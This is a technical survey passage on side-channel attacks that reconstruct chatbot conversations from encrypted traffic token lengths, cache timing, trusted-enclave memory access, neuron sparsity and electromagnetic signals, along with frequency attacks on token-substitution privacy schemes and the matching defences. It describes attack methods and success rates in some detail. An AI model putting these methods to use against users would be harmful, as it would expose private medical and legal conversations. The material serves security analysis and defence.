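OpenAI includes the obfuscation field by default, but programmers can switch it off to save bandwidth if they trust the network between their application and OpenAI. A newer page of OpenAI's reference still lists the setting. The field protects only the connection to OpenAI, so an application that sends the answer on to its users needs its own defence for that connection.

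Microsoft advises worried users to turn streaming off where they can, avoid sensitive topics on untrusted networks, and use a virtual private network (VPN), which sends all their traffic through an encrypted tunnel. A VPN can keep others on the same Wi-Fi from seeing which chatbot someone is using. It doesn't necessarily hide the pattern of the messages, since Dyer and colleagues classified web traffic that had also passed through an encrypted tunnel.

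## Reconstructing conversations after the defences, from late 2025

By late 2025, padding and grouping had made the original token-length attack useless against the websites of several leading chatbots. But many people use language models through other companies' applications, such as medical and legal assistants, which often stream answers without protection. In October 2025, Zhang and colleagues published a survey of these applications and introduced NetEcho, a system for reconstructing the user's question as well as the chatbot's answer. Earlier attacks had recovered only the answer or the topic.

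### Seven ways to deliver an answer

The survey sorts services by who runs the model and how its text reaches the user. An API is the interface that other software uses to call a model.

| Who runs the model | How the text is delivered | Protection | What an observer near the recipient can measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek and similar companies | Their own chatbot | None | Length of each token, bursts |
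| DeepSeek and similar companies | API | Groups of one to three tokens | Total length and size of each group |
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Their own chatbot | Grouping and padding | Messages of several thousand bytes |
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | API | Groups of about two tokens | Total length of each group |
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Another company's chatbot | Lost on the way | Length of each token |
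| A relay that pads, such as Cloudflare | Another company's chatbot | Lost on the way | Length of each token, often bursts |
| Anyone using vLLM or similar software | API | Groups set by speculative decoding | Total length and size of each group |

Only the third type has full protection. In the fifth and sixth, the model's operator protects its traffic, but the user doesn't benefit because the answer crosses two encrypted connections. The first runs from the operator to the application's server, which decrypts the messages and discards the padding. The server then sends the text to the user in new messages over the second connection.

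Vercel's *Stream Protocols*, the documentation for a popular toolkit for building such applications, describes the format of those new messages. Each "text-delta" message carries a piece of text and an identifier that stays the same throughout a block of text. The documented format has no padding field, so the size of the message changes only with the text.

Grouping can be lost in the same way. Zhang and colleagues recorded an 804-byte packet from DeepSeek's API that held three tokens, each in its own 264-byte wrapper, leaving 12 characters of text. Because the wrappers are separate, an application's server can unpack the three tokens and forward them one at a time. The application could pad or group the text again, but the common toolkits don't support this, and adding unexpected fields to a standard format can break other software.

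Zhang and colleagues wrote that, as far as they knew, only Cloudflare claimed to pad an API. OpenAI now pads its API by default too.

### Picking one topic out of ten

Zhang and colleagues first tested whether an observer could recognise the topic of a conversation. For the medical conversations, they used a collection of synthetic patients and asked which disease on a list best fitted a patient's symptoms. For the legal ones, they asked about clauses from real contracts. The topics were ten diseases for the medical questions and ten types of clause for the legal questions. They trained a classifier on several thousand recorded conversations and then used it to label new ones. Its input was either the number of tokens in each group or the counts and lengths together.

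| Service | Medical, counts only | Medical, with lengths | Legal, counts only | Legal, with lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's chatbot | 73.3% | 98.2% | 54.5% | 92.9% |
| DeepSeek's API | 72.6% | 93.7% | 53.8% | 88.7% |
| GPT-4o's API | 11.0% | 73.0% | 10.1% | 80.7% |
| Chatbot built on a GPT model | 11.2% | 92.0% | 10.5% | 89.2% |
| Chatbot built on Qwen3 | 77.7% | 91.6% | 64.9% | 89.6% |
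| Qwen3's API | 76.5% | 87.4% | 60.9% | 85.6% |

The token counts are very informative for DeepSeek and Qwen3, because both produce several tokens at once when the text is easy to predict. In DeepSeek's traffic, a group of three tokens often marked the start of a new line or section. About 98% of the packets from GPT-4o's API held exactly two tokens, so the counts carried almost no information and the classifier did no better than guessing.

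The two GPT rows are the best evidence of how downstream applications affect accuracy. On medical text, an observer who could measure only the total length of each pair was right 73.0% of the time. When an application split the pairs up again, accuracy rose to 92.0%. Differences between companies are harder to interpret because DeepSeek's answers were about three times as long as GPT-4o's, which gave the classifier more data.

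These leaks are serious because the name of the disease may be the most private fact in a conversation with a medical application. But the observer had recorded thousands of conversations from the same application, every new conversation belonged to one of the ten topics, and the medical questions all followed one template.

### From similar conversations to new text

The reconstruction models of 2024 needed retraining whenever a service changed how it grouped tokens. NetEcho separates the two kinds of knowledge that Bayes's rule combines. To estimate which texts are likely, it finds recorded conversations whose traces resemble the new one and gives them to a general language model as examples. The model then writes a similar answer, and the program steers it away from tokens that don't fit the measured lengths. The lengths therefore constrain NetEcho's output much more than they constrained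 the output of the 2024 models.

NetEcho can usually detect a wrong guess about the topic. If the examples concern the wrong disease, the language model has difficulty writing natural text with the required lengths and gives its output a low probability. NetEcho then tries the next most likely topics. Similarly, Shannon's codebreaker could reject a wrong key because it turned the message into gibberish.

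The user's question is harder to recover because the trace of the answer reflects it only indirectly. NetEcho ranks the questions from similar conversations, has a second language model suggest questions that might be closer, and submits these to the application. It keeps the suggestion whose answer produces the most similar trace. It adds the new conversations to its collection and repeats the process up to three times.

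Grouping tokens weakens the length constraint. Zhang and colleagues give the example of "Hello world", whose tokens have lengths of 5 and 6. An observer who can measure both lengths must also consider "Hello there". If the tokens arrive together, the observer knows only that the total is 11, which also fits "Dear friend" (4 and 7), "My pleasure" (2 and 9) and "I apologize" (1 and 10). There are ten ways to divide 11 characters between two tokens.

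To put a rough number on the loss, suppose that token lengths are independent and that every length from 1 to 10 is equally likely. Then

$$H(L_1, L_2) = 2\log_2 10 \approx 6.6 \text{ bits}, \qquad H(L_1 + L_2) \approx 4.0 \text{ bits}.$$

For a group of three tokens, the separate lengths would give an observer 10.0 bits. The total length would give only 4.4 bits, less than half a bit more than the observer learns from a pair.

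### What the 95% success rate measures

Zhang and colleagues tested the reconstruction on 1,200 conversations, 100 for each combination of service and subject. They counted a conversation as recovered if its similarity score, averaged over the question and the answer, passed 0.5, the threshold Weiss and colleagues had used. NetEcho recovered 95% of conversations on average, and its lowest rate was 78.6%.

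This test was far too easy for the material. Before NetEcho wrote anything, the medical answers it looked up already had an average similarity in meaning of 0.86 to the real answers, and the questions it looked up scored 0.94. When the researchers gave a second language model the user's actual question, its answer also scored 0.86. At that level, the measure can't distinguish a different patient's conversation from a fresh answer to the right question.

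The researchers also state that NetEcho recovers about 70% of the information in a conversation. This isn't information in Shannon's sense. It matches the average of three similarity scores, for characters, words and meaning, and their published figures allow the same calculation for the looked-up conversations:

| Average of the three scores | Looked up | After reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Medical answers | 0.57 | 0.66 |
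| Medical questions | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Legal answers | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Legal questions | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| All four | 0.60 | 0.71 |

So an observer who copied a similar conversation would have scored 60%. The test with the lowest success rate used medical conversations with Qwen3's API, and its average was 0.69 before and after reconstruction.

Some of that 60% still comes from the trace, because NetEcho used the trace to choose which conversations to look up. The rest comes from the narrow subject, in which any two conversations share much of their wording. A comparison with a conversation picked at random from the same collection would show how much the subject contributes alone, but Zhang and colleagues don't report one. In *SkillWatermark*, Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) similarly criticise NetEcho for working in specialised fields and depending on their structured vocabulary.

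The trace's own contribution is clearest in the wording of the answers. In each cell of the table below, the first figure measures matching characters and the second measures shared words.

| Source of the text | Lengths the observer had | Medical answers | Legal answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked-up conversations | not enforced | 0.32, 0.54 | 0.42, 0.63 |
| DeepSeek's chatbot | each token | 0.45, 0.57 | 0.90, 0.88 |
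| DeepSeek's API | groups | 0.38, 0.46 | 0.71, 0.76 |
| GPT-4o's API | groups | 0.47, 0.57 | 0.49, 0.62 |
| Chatbot built on a GPT model | each token | 0.85, 0.82 | 0.86, 0.86 |
| Chatbot built on Qwen3 | each token | 0.48, 0.61 | 0.94, 0.94 |
| Qwen3's API | groups | 0.33, 0.47 | 0.72, 0.78 |

With single-token lengths, the reconstructed legal answers matched the originals nearly word for word. The reconstructed medical answers did too for the GPT-based chatbot, even though the observer had to use a different company's model to write them. These gains are much too large to come from knowing the subject alone. With GPT-4o's API, which groups tokens, the reconstructed legal answers shared no more words with the originals than the looked-up answers did, and were slightly further from the originals in meaning.

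Word overlap also fell in two of the medical tests, both of which used grouped lengths. This is probably because the looked-up answers contained the right stock phrases, and the length constraint made the model replace some of them with other words of the same total length. These errors affected longer answers more, and the published scores cover only the first 300 tokens.

### A different tokeniser, more topics and better defences

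NetEcho applies the length constraint token by token, so it needs a model that splits text in nearly the same way as the target. Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of a mismatch on legal answers from Qwen3, before any of the repeated improvements. When they replaced an identical copy of Qwen3 with a DeepSeek model whose tokeniser was a variant with a smaller vocabulary, similarity fell by about 9% if the observer could measure each token's length and 3% if the tokens came in groups. A group's total length depends less on where the tokeniser splits a word. The pieces of "severability" add up to twelve characters in both of the splits described earlier.

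The test doesn't isolate the tokeniser's effect, because the replacement model also had 7 billion parameters instead of 32 billion and may have written worse guesses for that reason. It is also weak evidence about tokenisers that divide common words differently, since the two tested were closely related.

A larger test used 100 types of contract clause and 80,000 conversations, which cost $1,000 to collect. Some types were rare, and "Books" had only 0.6% as many examples as "Governing Laws". The classifier still picked the right type 92% of the time for the GPT-based chatbot and 80% for the API, about the same as with ten types. The much larger collection of recordings probably made up for the harder task. The reconstructions were worse for the 5% of conversations least like anything in the collection, but they improved on the looked-up text by about as much as usual.

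The researchers also simulated stronger defences. With padding, topics could be recognised only from the group counts. Topic recognition was then close to guessing for GPT-4o, which consistently groups tokens in pairs, but between 54 and 78% for DeepSeek and Qwen3. Padding is therefore most effective when the size of the groups doesn't depend on the text. If OpenAI's default padding makes its messages equal in size, the 73.0% for GPT-4o's API no longer applies when the padding is on.

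Adding one decoy packet for every ten real ones hardly changed accuracy, but adding one for every real packet reduced it to between 12 and 39%. In McDonald and Bar Or's test, two decoys for every message gave much weaker protection, although their observer had to recognise only one topic. Zhang and colleagues don't say whether their classifier was trained on traffic with decoys, as a well-prepared observer's would be.

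### A shared benchmark in 2026

Each of these studies used its own recordings of traffic, so their results are hard to compare. In September 2026, Pouryousef and colleagues released a public collection of recordings for testing different methods on the same data. Their observer tries to identify the model, the category of the prompt, or the task that a group of AI agents is working on. They did not try to reconstruct text, so their results neither confirm nor contradict NetEcho's.

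For the first two, the ten models were small and open, with roughly 3 to 15 billion parameters, and ran on the researchers' own server. The recordings therefore lack the defences that commercial services use and the interference from a busy internet connection.

The 76.7% accuracy for prompt categories comes from the paper's abstract, but the detailed results are lower. On prompts not used in its training, the classifier was right 65.1% of the time using all the traffic and 67.4% using only the answers. Request size partly revealed the category, because summarisation prompts include the text to be summarised. Their median size was 1,388 bytes, compared with 78 to 283 bytes for the other categories. The answer-only figure is therefore more informative, and it is still about four times the accuracy of guessing. The classifier most often confused programming with mathematics, whose answers arrive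 at a similar pace.

Rephrasing the prompts lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 69.5%, but the researchers tested this only for identifying the model. They rephrased by adding instructions before and after each prompt, which is different from a user asking the same thing in other words. Li and colleagues came closer to that with 30 conversations about planets and 30 about black holes. The traffic formed two separate clusters when the wording was fixed, but the clusters overlapped completely after a language model rewrote the questions in various styles. Two topics are too few for a general conclusion, but the result is a reason to doubt that NetEcho's accuracy on template questions would carry over to questions people write themselves.

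*Agents* are programs in which a language model plans and carries out a task over many steps. Pouryousef and colleagues had teams of two to five agents work on ten kinds of task, including contract analysis, clinical reasoning and fixing software bugs. The number of recorded runs is 2,838 in the abstract but 3,970 in the main text. The observer could record the agents' exchanges with the model but not their messages to one another.

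| Agents observed | All agents talk to each other | A planner coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| One | 66.5% | 78.0% |
| Up to four | 84.3% | 85.9% |

Random guessing would be right 10% of the time, so a team gets limited protection when an eavesdropper sees only part of its traffic. Changing how the team was organised made more difference. A classifier trained on one arrangement was right 83% of the time on that arrangement, but only 52% of the time on the other.

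*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a November paper on finding unapproved AI agents inside companies, considers this kind of traffic analysis as a tool for employers. It accepts that traffic can reveal what agents do, but notes that an employer would need a place to record the traffic and a trained classifier for every agent and provider. The result would be a probability that doesn't identify the program or employee responsible.

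## Token traces in shared hardware, 2025 and 2026

A language model that runs on the user's own computer sends nothing over a network, so it leaves none of the traces described so far. Many people run models this way for privacy. But the computer still has to look tokens up in tables to convert between text and the numbers the model works with. Each token has its own place in memory, and another program on the same machine can sometimes work out which place the processor has just read.

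This is possible because programs share the processor's *cache*, a small memory that holds recently used data and is faster to read than main memory. One program can't read another's data there, but it can time its own memory accesses and detect when the other program's activity has made them faster or slower.

A model's software uses such tables at three points. The tokeniser looks up the token number for each piece of the prompt. The *embedding table* turns each number into a list of values the model can calculate with. After the model chooses its next token, the *decode table* turns that token's number back into text.

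Two papers from May 2025 exploited the embedding table. *Spill The Beans* (Adiletta and Sunar, 2025) recovered up to 80 to 90% of an API key (a random password that programs use to access a service) and 40% of English text from a single observation of each. The rates depended heavily on which tokens were monitored. A random key has no redundancy that a model of English could use to fill in gaps, so the attack must have identified most of the key's tokens directly from the cache.

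Gao, Hu and colleagues recovered both sides of a conversation in *I Know What You Said* (2025). Their reconstructions differed from the original by an average of 5.2% of the characters for the model's output and 17.3% for the user's input.

Both attacks depend on particular memory settings. The second fails when the whole model fits on the graphics chip, because the chip then does the embedding lookup.

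### Sixty-four symbols

*Detokenization Leaks*, by Weiss and colleagues from the laboratory behind the 2024 token-length attack, examines the decode table. Software normally keeps this table on the main processor even when the model runs on a graphics chip. The observer is a program that needs no special privileges but must run on the same processor core as the model's software. Many processors can run two programs at once on each core, and both programs then use the core's innermost cache.

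That cache has only 64 sections, and an entry's position in memory determines which section it uses. Many tokens share each section, so even a perfect reading of the section would leave about 500 candidates from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, or about 2,000 from a vocabulary of 128,000. The measurements are also noisy. When the researchers tried to identify a token from a single measurement, they were right less than 1% of the time.

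They therefore stopped trying to identify single tokens. They sorted the tokens into 64 groups with similar measurements and gave each group a symbol, so an answer became a series of symbols. They then trained one language model to translate the symbols of the opening into text and another to translate the rest, as in 2024.

Suppose the symbol for "rash" also stands for "Tuesday", "seven" and several hundred other tokens. Few of them make sense after "I need more details about your". "Case" and "trip" would, and they are as long as "rash", but they probably have different symbols, because a token's place in the table has little to do with its length or meaning.

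Sixty-four equally common symbols could supply $\log_2 64 = 6$ bits per token. In the tests, about 75% of measurements ended up in the right group. If the errors are spread evenly over the other 63 groups, the information left is

$$6 - \left(0.25\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.25} + 0.75\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.75} + 0.25\log_2 63\right) \approx 3.7 \text{ bits}.$$

This happens to match the average uncertainty of a token in the Reddit stories, given its context. It isn't enough to recover every token, though, because part of what a symbol reveals is already clear from the surrounding words.

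For the main tests, the researchers took answers from UltraChat, the collection used in 2024, and removed near-duplicates and generic replies such as refusals. The results below are for one laptop and one program for running models. Phi-3-mini has a smaller vocabulary than Llama 3.

| Result | Phi-3-mini, 32,000 tokens | Llama 3, 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| First 32 tokens, counted as a success | 57.5% | 39.7% |
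| First 32 tokens, every character right | 16.3% | 4.8% |
| Whole answer, counted as a success | 85.2% | 72.0% |
| Whole answer, every character right | 0.4% | 0.1% |

An AI judge decided whether each reconstruction succeeded. The paper describes the test as one of equivalent meaning, but the judge's instructions for UltraChat were looser. The judge was told to accept a reconstruction with the same "topic, intent, structure, style, or key points", even a partial or noisy one. It passed a reconstruction that turned "weight loss strategies" into "weight loss surgery" and another that changed a question about Yale's medical school to one about Ohio State.

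The looser test probably explains part of the higher success rate for whole answers, since a longer text is more likely to touch on the right topic. But average word overlap for Phi-3-mini also rose, from 77% to 83%, so the later passages seem to have been easier to reconstruct.

When the researchers replaced the 64 symbols with a single one, which removed all the information in the trace, success fell to almost zero. Stock phrases and a lenient judge therefore don't explain the success rates on their own.

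For a second collection, of medical answers, the judge had to find the same specific symptoms, conditions or treatments in the original and the reconstruction. The diagnosis in one original was oral thrush, a yeast infection of the mouth. The reconstruction gave the cause as "traumatic injury or Oral Thrush or hemorrhage", but it correctly named two of the four recommended antifungal drugs. An observer who knew what those drugs treat could have worked out the diagnosis.

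### From assembled recordings to a live agent

For these main tests, the researchers joined recordings of individual token lookups, 50 per token, to match existing answers, rather than recording a model as it wrote. This let them test many texts but left out some of the disturbances in a running system.

They therefore also recorded OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, as it used Phi-3-mini to respond to prompts from UltraChat. Success on the first 32 tokens fell to 30.1%, from 61.6% for assembled recordings on a similar desktop computer. The researchers attribute the drop to irregular timing and poorly aligned measurements. They also had less training data, with 25,000 prompts instead of about 287,000 answers, so an observer with more data might do better.

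The attack's success also depends on the processor. On a newer laptop chip, assembled recordings gave success rates of 38.4% for Phi-3-mini and 32.0% for Llama 3. The attack doesn't work on some of that chip's cores, which run only one program at a time.

The observer must already have a program running on the victim's machine. If that program runs under the user's own account, it may have easier ways to read a conversation, such as opening a saved chat history. The attack is therefore more worrying on computers that several people share, or where the operating system blocks programs from reading each other's files.

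### Learning the common tokens first

Before reconstructing any text, the observer has to learn which measurements go with which tokens. To do this, the observer uses the same running copy of the model and compares its output with the cache activity. Weiss and colleagues started with the tokens that occur most often in UltraChat. With 250 requests of ten tokens each, they could cover at most 2,500 tokens, or 8% of Phi-3-mini's vocabulary. The profiling took about six minutes and gave a success rate above 55%, compared with 57.5% for a complete profile.

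Zipf's law explains why so few tokens are enough. If frequencies followed the law exactly, the 2,500 most common tokens out of 32,000 would account for

$$\frac{\sum_{r=1}^{2500} 1/r}{\sum_{r=1}^{32000} 1/r} \approx \frac{8.40}{10.95} \approx 77\%$$

of running text. The language model has to guess the other tokens from their context. Many of those are the rarer words that make a text private, and a judge who accepts the right topic may not penalise mistakes in them much.

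An observer could avoid unusual requests by learning from ordinary conversations, but this took about 7,650 requests and three hours to reach a success rate of about 53%. Common tokens appear constantly in conversation, but the observer must wait longer for the others. Under the same exact law, the token ranked 2,500th would appear about once in 27,000 tokens, or once in roughly 120 answers of the average length in the 2024 study.

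### Is vocabulary size the cause?

Weiss and colleagues attribute Llama 3's lower success rates to its larger vocabulary, which means each symbol can stand for four times as many tokens. Most other differences between the two models, such as ability and writing style, can't explain the gap, because neither model wrote the test answers. The researchers split the same texts with each model's tokeniser.

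Phi-3-mini was easier to attack in all twelve matched comparisons, which covered the first 32 tokens and used two computers, two programs and three collections of text. The gap ranged from 6 to 40 percentage points and was always larger on the laptop than on the desktop. The vocabularies were the same on both machines, so the quality of the measurements must also matter.

The tokenisers also split words differently, and 32 tokens from a larger vocabulary probably cover slightly more text, which makes an exact match harder. Most of Llama 3's additional tokens are rare in English, so four times as many tokens per symbol doesn't mean four times as many plausible words. Vocabulary size is a likely cause of part of the gap, but its exact contribution is unknown. A cleaner test would train tokenisers with several vocabulary sizes on the same text and change nothing else.

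### Traces in protected hardware

Companies that run models in the cloud can use a *trusted execution environment*, hardware that encrypts a program's memory and isolates it even from the operator of the computer. Meta uses this kind of protection for a feature that summarises WhatsApp messages. As with network encryption, the protection doesn't hide every pattern in how the data is used. The operator can't read the memory but can still find out which parts of it the program accesses.

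The tokeniser is an obvious target because it handles the user's prompt directly. *OTRO* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why the tokeniser's lookups reveal so much. To tokenise a word by byte-pair encoding, the software looks up each character and then each neighbouring pair, merges the pair with the highest priority, and repeats.

To process the word "the" with the small vocabulary from the earlier example, where "_" stands for the space, the software first looks up the pairs "_ + t", "t + h" and "h + e". Next it looks up "_ + th" and "th + e", which shows that it has merged "t" and "h". Anyone who knows the merge rules and can identify the lookups can work out the word.

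This trace is much more precise than the 64 symbols on a laptop, because the operator controls the machine and can locate each memory access to within 64 bytes. The TDXRay attack used it against Intel's protected environment and, according to Lee and colleagues, reconstructed prompts with over 90% similarity to the originals.

In *SparSEEty*, Jo, Park and colleagues (2026) found a second leak in the same environment, one that doesn't involve a token table. For any token, many of a model's *neurons*, its basic calculating units, output zero. Some software saves time by not reading those neurons' stored values. The operator can tell which values the software reads, and so learn which neurons were active.

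Each neuron has two observable states, so 15 of them can in theory distinguish $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ tokens. Jo and colleagues monitored up to 100 neurons in the first layer. They went through the possible tokens from most to least probable, given the text so far, and chose the first one that would produce the observed pattern. With 100 neurons, the reconstructions had BLEU scores above 0.95 for all five models. BLEU measures shared word sequences, and a score of 1 is a perfect match. The monitoring slowed the model by 3.7 to 7.2%.

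With fewer neurons, the errors tended to occur where context helped little. The system reconstructed one question correctly from 40 neurons, except that it changed the date "19 April 1984" to "19 April 2001". With 30 neurons, it changed the month of a visit from November to September.

Vocabulary size made little difference here, although it ranged from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. This is consistent with the explanation for Llama 3, because a hundred yes-or-no answers allow far more patterns than any vocabulary has tokens, whereas 64 symbols allow far fewer.

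The attack works only on software that skips inactive neurons, a shortcut the researchers added themselves for two of the five models. The attack also requires a copy of the model. Providers can stop the leak by turning the shortcut off, but the shortcut can make a model up to twice as fast. Moving the busiest half of the neurons to a graphics chip protected one model almost completely, with a score of 0.03, but text from three others was still fully readable from 50 of the remaining neurons.

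### Electromagnetic emissions

An attacker can collect the last kind of trace without running a program on the machine. Processors give off faint electromagnetic signals that vary with the data they handle. Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, recorded these signals from a Raspberry Pi 5, a small, cheap computer, while it ran a Llama model with one billion parameters. They put a probe against the circuit board, below the processor.

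The leak comes from the model's final step, which multiplies an internal summary of the text by a large table to score every token in the vocabulary. The signal varies with the numbers in this calculation. The locations the processor reads reveal nothing, because it reads the entire table each time.

The researchers identified the right word 97.2% of the time when choosing among 50 sensitive words, such as "cancer" and "depression". They then used the signal to estimate the internal summary itself, which let them score all 128,256 tokens. The right token ranked first 94.3% of the time for the 50 words they had trained on.

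For 25 words outside the training data, the right token was among the top 100 in 67% of cases but almost never among the top five. A list of 100 candidates is still far shorter than one of 128,256, and context might narrow it further, as it did with the cache symbols. Alhalawani and colleagues did not test this because they recovered only one word at a time.

The laboratory conditions were very favourable to the attack. The researchers collected over 2,400 recordings of each word, nearly always from the same prompt, and the word was always the second token of the answer. They fixed the processor's speed and used an electrical signal from the computer to mark the start of the calculation. They expect an attacker could work around these limits but haven't shown it. They suggest metal shielding and randomising the order of the calculations as defences, but didn't test either.

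### Defences and their costs

Weiss and colleagues discuss several ways to protect the decode table. The software could rearrange the table while it runs, which would make what the observer has learned about it useless. But the observer could learn the new layout in about six minutes, so rearranging it every hour would leave it exposed for most of the hour. Restarting the model has the same effect and the same weakness, and the user has to wait while it loads.

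This attack fails if programs can't share a core, because no other program can then use the innermost cache at the same time. But preventing this sharing can slow a computer by 25 to 35%, and it does little against a cloud operator, who has other ways to observe memory accesses.

Intel said in *TDXRay* (2026), a security notice about the tokeniser attack, that software inside the protected environment can prevent such leaks by following Intel's guidance. In practice, the software's memory accesses must not depend on the text.

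*Oblivious RAM* is a general method for hiding which table entries software reads. In its simplest form, the software stores the table in a secret random order, along with some dummy entries. The first time it needs an entry, it reads it and keeps a private copy. If it needs the entry again, it uses the copy and reads an unused dummy instead. The observer therefore sees each lookup go to a new, random place, and can't count frequencies to tell common entries from rare ones. After a certain number of lookups, the software has to shuffle the whole table again.

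In Lee and colleagues' tests, this method made the tokeniser 3.6 times slower without the shuffles and 114 times slower with them. A more complex method that spreads the work out made it 19.3 times slower and, on average, tripled the wait for the first token of the answer.

A tokeniser's tables never change, so OTRO can avoid most of that delay by keeping 26 to 40 differently shuffled copies of them. While one copy handles lookups, it reshuffles the used ones in the background. It also splits a long prompt into chunks, so the graphics chip can start on one chunk while the tokeniser prepares the next.

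For prompts of 2,000 words, the wait for the first token was still roughly a quarter of a second, about twice as long as without protection. At 100,000 words, OTRO was 2 to 4% faster than the unprotected system for three of the four models, probably because of the chunking, which an unprotected system could also use. For the fourth model, Gemma-4B, the wait remained 1.4 to 1.9 times as long even for long prompts, because this small model processes text faster than the software can reshuffle the copies. The copies take up 1.2 to 2.4 gigabytes of memory, which matters little on a large server but would strain a laptop.

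Lee and colleagues also protected the decode table, using the more complex method. A model generates only one token every few tens of milliseconds, which leaves plenty of time for each lookup, and the speed of generation changed by less than 1%. The same approach should in principle stop the leak that Weiss and colleagues found, although Lee and colleagues tested it only on a server.

OTRO doesn't hide the length of the prompt. Lee and colleagues imagined an observer trying to identify one prompt out of 20,000 real ones, which takes 14.3 bits of information. The observer gets 8.75 bits from the length in bytes, which leaves about 46 candidates, and another 3.9 bits from the number of lookups, which leaves about three. The software can hide the number of lookups by padding it with dummy ones, which leaves the observer with about 46 candidates again. Real users can type far more than 20,000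 different prompts, so length alone would rarely identify one.

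## Frequency matching when every token has a fixed substitute

An observer who sees only token lengths can't tell whether two four-letter words are the same word. Some systems reveal this by replacing each item with the same code every time it occurs. Even if a strong modern cipher produces the codes, an observer can count them, as al-Kindi counted symbols. In these systems, the observer is usually the company that stores the data or runs the language model.

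### Encrypted databases and search

A hospital that keeps its records on another company's server may want the server to find all patients with diabetes without being able to read the records. *Deterministic encryption* makes this possible by always turning the same value into the same code. The hospital sends the code for "diabetes", and the server returns the records that contain it. But anyone with a copy of the database can count the codes and compare them with public health statistics. For a column with 1,000 patients, the result might be:

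| Code | Patients | Diagnosis with the same rank | Share in public statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| K7 | 480 | high blood pressure | 46% |
| Q2 | 270 | diabetes | 29% |
| M9 | 130 | asthma | 13% |
| B4 | 120 | hepatitis | 12% |

This is *rank matching*. The first two rows are safe guesses. The counts for the last two codes differ by only ten patients, so the observer would confuse them if this hospital treated slightly more hepatitis than asthma.

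In *Inference Attacks on Property-Preserving Encrypted Databases*, Naveed, Kamara and Wright (2015) simulated frequency-matching attacks on records from 200 large US hospitals. In at least 99% of the hospitals, they correctly worked out whether each patient had died, and in at least 51%, how severe each patient's illness was. Columns like these are easy targets because they have few possible values. If the column recording deaths has only two codes and one is much rarer, the rarer one almost certainly means that the patient died.

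Encrypted search systems have a similar weakness. The server stores documents it can't read, and the customer searches them by sending a code for a keyword. The server learns which documents match each code, and therefore how many documents any two codes have in common. Suppose three keywords match 20 documents each, so their ranks reveal nothing:

| Keywords | Expected documents in common | Codes | Observed documents in common |
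|---|---|---|---|
| rash, cream | 12 | P, R | 11 |
| cream, invoice | 5 | R, T | 6 |
| rash, invoice | 1 | P, T | 1 |

R belongs to both of the larger overlaps, so it must be "cream". That makes P "rash" and T "invoice".

Islam, Kuzu and Kantarcioglu (2012) introduced this *co-occurrence matching* in *Access Pattern Disclosure on Searchable Encryption*. Trying every possible assignment is impractical with more than a few keywords, so their program started with a random assignment and kept swapping keywords to improve the fit. On emails from the energy company Enron, it identified about 80% of the searches.

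*Leakage-Abuse Attacks Against Searchable Encryption* (Cash, Grubbs and colleagues, 2015) found that the attack worked well only if the observer already knew nearly all the documents. A server might know them if the customer had previously stored them unencrypted. With that knowledge, a simpler method did better. Of the 500 most common keywords in the Enron emails, 63% appeared in a number of emails that no other keyword shared, so the count alone identified them. The method then identified most of the remaining keywords by counting how many emails each had in common with the keywords already identified.

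*Frequency-Smoothing Encryption* (Lacharité and Paterson, 2018) revives homophones as a defence. In the hospital's database, high blood pressure might get 46 codes, diabetes 29, asthma 13 and hepatitis 12, so that each code appears in about 1% of the records. The hospital needs good estimates of how common each diagnosis is, and has to send all 29 codes to find its diabetes patients. Lacharité and Paterson designed the scheme to protect against an observer who steals a copy of the database. An observer who also watches the searches could see which 29 codes the hospital requests together.

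### A secret vocabulary

A user of a language model can apply the same idea to tokens. *AlienLM* (Kim and Kang, 2026) pairs up the tokens in a model's vocabulary and keeps the list of pairs secret. In its simplest example, "come" is paired with "world" and "here" with "cup", so "come here" becomes "world cup". The user's software makes the substitutions before sending a prompt and reverses them in the reply. The provider handles only the substituted text, but it can still count the tokens and measure their timing.

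An ordinary model can't follow such text, so Kim and Kang retrain it on up to 450,000 examples with the same substitutions. Across four models, the retrained versions kept 82 to 87% of the original average score on seven tests. These percentages understate the loss because most of the tests are multiple-choice, so guessing earns some points. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge where guessing scores about 25%, Llama 3's score fell from 67% to 47%.

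With random pairs of tokens, the models kept only 48 to 73% of their scores. AlienLM therefore pairs tokens that have similar meanings but different spellings, using an open model to measure similarity.

*Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from ByteDance and Nanjing University, presents AloePri, a method that avoids the retraining but requires the user to have a copy of the model. The user's software shuffles the vocabulary completely at random, rearranges the model's token tables to match, and disguises the model's other stored values so that the provider can't simply compare them with the original. On a large DeepSeek model, accuracy fell by at most 3.5%.

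Both schemes are substitution ciphers with a very large alphabet, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge.

### What frequency counts recovered

Kim and Kang ranked the substituted tokens by frequency and matched them with the tokens of public texts, but recovered less than 0.01% of the vocabulary. They attribute this to token frequencies being relatively flat beyond the most common few, whereas letter frequencies are very uneven, with five letters making up over 40% of English text.

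The frequencies do keep falling, as Zipf's law predicts, but neighbouring ranks become too similar to separate. If 128,000 tokens followed the law exactly, the token at rank $r$ would occur about

$$c = \frac{N}{12.3\,r}$$

times in a text of $N$ tokens. The next token would occur about $c/r$ times fewer. By chance alone, the difference between two such counts varies by about $\sqrt{2c}$. The real difference is larger than this only if $c$ is more than $2r^2$, which requires

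$$N > 25\,r^3 .$$

| Rank to separate from the next | Text needed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25,000 tokens |
| 100 | 25 million tokens |
| 1,000 | 25 billion tokens |

Even this is optimistic, since it assumes the public texts have exactly the same frequencies as the user's. Rank matching will therefore recover only a few dozen tokens from any realistic amount of text.

The figure of 0.01% still understates how much text an observer could read, because it counts each token in the vocabulary once, however often it occurs. In a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, 0.01% is about 12 tokens, but if token frequencies follow the same law exactly, the 12 most common make up a quarter of running text. These would mostly be punctuation marks and words such as "the", so the observer would learn little about the text's subject.

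Lin and colleagues tested frequency attacks on a collection of Chinese medical questions and answers, using three kinds of comparison text. In the first attack, the observer listed the 10 or 100 tokens closest in frequency to each substitute.

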